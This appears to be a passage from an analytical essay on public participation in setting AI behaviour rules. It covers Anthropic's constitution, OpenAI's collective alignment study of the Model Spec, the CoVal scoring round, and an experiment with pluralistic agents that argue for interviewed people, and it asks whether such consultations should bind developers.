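Anthropic has since dropped the list format. In January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, it published a new constitution, a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, uses it at several stages of training, and expects to keep revising it. While writing it, the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it describes no public vote. For later versions, it expects to consult more experts, in fields such as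 law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

The new format would also make the 2023 exercise harder to repeat. A thousand people can vote on whether an AI should avoid racist remarks, but it is less clear how they would vote on several pages of reasoning about honesty. They could vote on disputed cases instead, which is roughly what OpenAI had people do.

### OpenAI's comparison with the Model Spec

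OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the study that produced the basic-income prompt. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Language models had written the responses to represent a range of views about the best answer. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave. It then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and compared those rankings with the participants'.

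They agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about what the model should be willing to say, particularly when it came to politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how the model read the Spec. One sentence in the Spec has the model generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could apply differently. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's ability to guess what people like, whatever the Spec contains. Even high agreement doesn't give the public power over the Spec.

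### From rankings to new wording

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in participants' rankings and explanations and drafted the changes. The ranking model then applied each amended version, and the system kept the changes that brought the model's rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read participants' preferences and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported or contradicted each one.

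The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one person can't read everything with many more participants.

Neither method is a social choice rule of the kind described in earlier sections. The automated method has a clear test, increased agreement with the crowd, but its result also depends on which changes the reasoning model generates and how the ranking model interprets them. OpenAI published no rule that would let an outsider derive the revised Spec from the rankings. It focused on participants' shared preferences and left their disagreements for future research.

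Staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the data couldn't show. They adopted some, deferred others and set others aside, according to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic and whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | Clarified the existing wording |
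| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work on safeguards |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three cases. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups, so the adopted proposal mostly spelled out OpenAI's existing position. Many participants wanted to allow tailored political content, but OpenAI considered it dangerous, and the company's view prevailed. OpenAI had already intended to allow erotica, and participants agreed, but the wording still didn't change.

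Three proposals are too few to estimate how much influence the public had, especially since OpenAI also adopted other proposals. But the adopted change in the table is weak evidence of influence, because OpenAI could have made it without asking anyone.

OpenAI didn't show its final proposals to the participants and acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant. For instance, someone who ranked a persuasive speech above a refusal might have liked the writing but still opposed a general rule allowing such speeches.

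### A later round

In January 2026, OpenAI went back to many of the same people for a different purpose. Participants in the original study had also rated criteria for a good response, and Hitzig and colleagues wanted to know whether these criteria could predict how people would rank new responses. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries, and had them rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts.

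To score a response, they multiplied the average rating of each criterion it met by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated that criterion, then added up the results. Sixteen raters therefore count for only twice as much as one. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 10 points, and so does one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. Nobody else saw or rated the criteria that participants wrote. Finally, they divided the total by the highest score a response could achieve.

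When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. Random guessing would get half right in both cases.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For the basic income prompt, the full version contains a criterion for leaving the conclusion to the user (behaviour B) and one for weighing both sides to reach a conclusion (behaviour C), and both had positive average ratings. The short version replaces them with a single criterion for presenting thorough pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion, which keeps B but not C. A language model helped to merge the criteria and people reviewed the result, but nobody held a vote between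 B and C.

They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They present the scores as a way to diagnose how models behave, and don't treat a higher score as always better. The new round tested whether the criteria predict people's rankings. Participants could not approve or reject changes to the Model Spec.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final updates. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. OpenAI has also promised not to add hidden instructions in ChatGPT that deliberately make the model less objective, which would rule out one way of bypassing a public vote. But OpenAI's own staff can amend the document that contains this promise.

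### Agents that speak for people

Both companies gathered people's views once, and staff did the rest. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tried to keep people's views represented while someone writes the policy. They tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents.

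The researchers began with simulated people. In all 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the participants agreed at the earliest possible point, because a suitably worded statement satisfied everyone. The researchers therefore switched to dividing up a budget, where more for one priority means less for another. On AI and privacy, for example, the simulated participants had to split 100% between consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. After each round of discussion, a separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget.

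In 5,947 of these discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. They scored this as 100 minus the total variation distance in percentage points, so 100 means the person got exactly the budget they wanted. A high score alone could be luck, but differences in scores between randomly assigned instructions show influence.

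Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence if they spoke later or stated the person's preferred numbers. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than giving them honestly, whereas some voting rules reward exaggeration. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. These differences between models conflict with anonymity, because two people who swapped preferences but kept their own agents could change the result.

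The study with real people had 746 participants, whom the researchers recruited to resemble the US population. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different kind of footing:

- Direct discussion: the participant argued with four AI agents that played other people.
- Pluralistic agents: an agent interviewed the participant and then took the participant's place in the discussion.
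- Single AI: the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion, using four simulated interviews as well.

Participants preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The same calculation on the published effect sizes gives about 58% when participants compared the three processes directly, and 40% for ratings during the discussions. Agents were clearly better than the single AI on every measure, but how close they came to direct discussion depends on the measure.

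Some people commented that their agent had represented them accurately. Others felt they had no say after the interview, and one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". People revised their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion (15.4 percentage points on average) than after an agent spoke for them (13.9). Discussion can change what a person wants, but an agent that takes their place can draw only on the earlier interview.

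Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. In the experiment, however, the agent replaced the person after the interview. An agent would add to participation only where the person would otherwise take no part, for example because there are too many discussions to attend or the subject is too technical, and the experiment didn't test those cases. Each participant was also the only human in the discussion, so the study couldn't show how agents would handle a dispute between real people. The budgets had no effect on actual policy.

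### Binding and advisory results

No developer in these cases agreed in advance to put the public's decision into a product. Other developers may have done so, but the best-documented consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI were both advisory. Anthropic came closest to a commitment. The organisers told participants that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and Anthropic trained one, but only for research.

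| Case | What became of people's answers | Published rule | Status of the result | Who could revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Aggregate of statements with support in both groups | Yes, with votes and code | Used in a research model; advisory for Claude | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study | Proposals based on widely shared preferences | No rule that determines the changes | Advisory | OpenAI |
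| CoVal | Full set of ratings, and a short aggregate | Yes for the scores; partly for the short version | Diagnostic | Anyone can rescore the published data |
| Pluralistic agents | One budget per discussion | No, a language model wrote the budget | Experimental | The Policy Writer, during the discussion |

None of the four used distribution matching to decide how a model should behave. CoVal's full version preserves the spread of opinion, but as data for others to study. The two companies looked for common ground, so people who disagreed with the majority affected the result mostly by keeping ideas out of it.

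By the standards of the Democracy Levels framework, the two companies' consultations were at L1, where the developer asks for recommendations and interprets them as it likes. A publicly stated scoring rule doesn't raise the level, because it lets anyone check that Anthropic counted the votes correctly, but the result didn't oblige the company to change Claude.

### Why developers keep the last word

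OpenAI gives several reasons for reviewing what the public wants. Some risks don't show up when people judge one response at a time. A participant may reasonably find a single persuasive message aimed at young parents harmless, but the company has to consider a campaign that generates millions of them. Participants also didn't have to weigh principles against each other, such as freedom for adults against the safety of children who might access the same material.

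Another reason is feasibility, since a rule that depends on a user's intentions is of little use if the model can't reliably infer them. The study's participants were also about 1,000 people who could read English and chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of everyone who uses ChatGPT.

These are good reasons not to adopt every result automatically, but they don't justify letting the company alone decide which results to reject. Bachmann and colleagues object that a small number of people still make most of the important choices about AI systems. To keep technical arguments from overriding public input, they want people to decide democratically how much weight each stakeholder group gets.

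The reasons also call for different remedies. If participants can't see a risk, the developer can explain it and ask again. On tailored political messages, OpenAI could have told participants about mass targeting and asked whether they still wanted the change. If a change isn't feasible yet, a delay is justified, and people could approve a rule that takes effect once the safeguards work. As for small samples, the staff who review the proposals are a smaller and much less representative group than the participants, even if they know more about the technology.

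A company won't always be able to explain the risks, because it may have evidence of misuse that it can't publish without helping others copy that misuse. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could represent people in discussions that involve private information. Those people would then have no way to check whether the secret evidence justified the result, or whether their agents had argued well.

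A veto with criteria fixed in advance would address much of the developers' concern. OpenAI could, for example, commit to adopting any change that a properly informed sample supports, unless an outside panel finds that it would create a serious safety risk or can't be built. The company could still stop a dangerous proposal, but it would have to persuade the panel of the danger.
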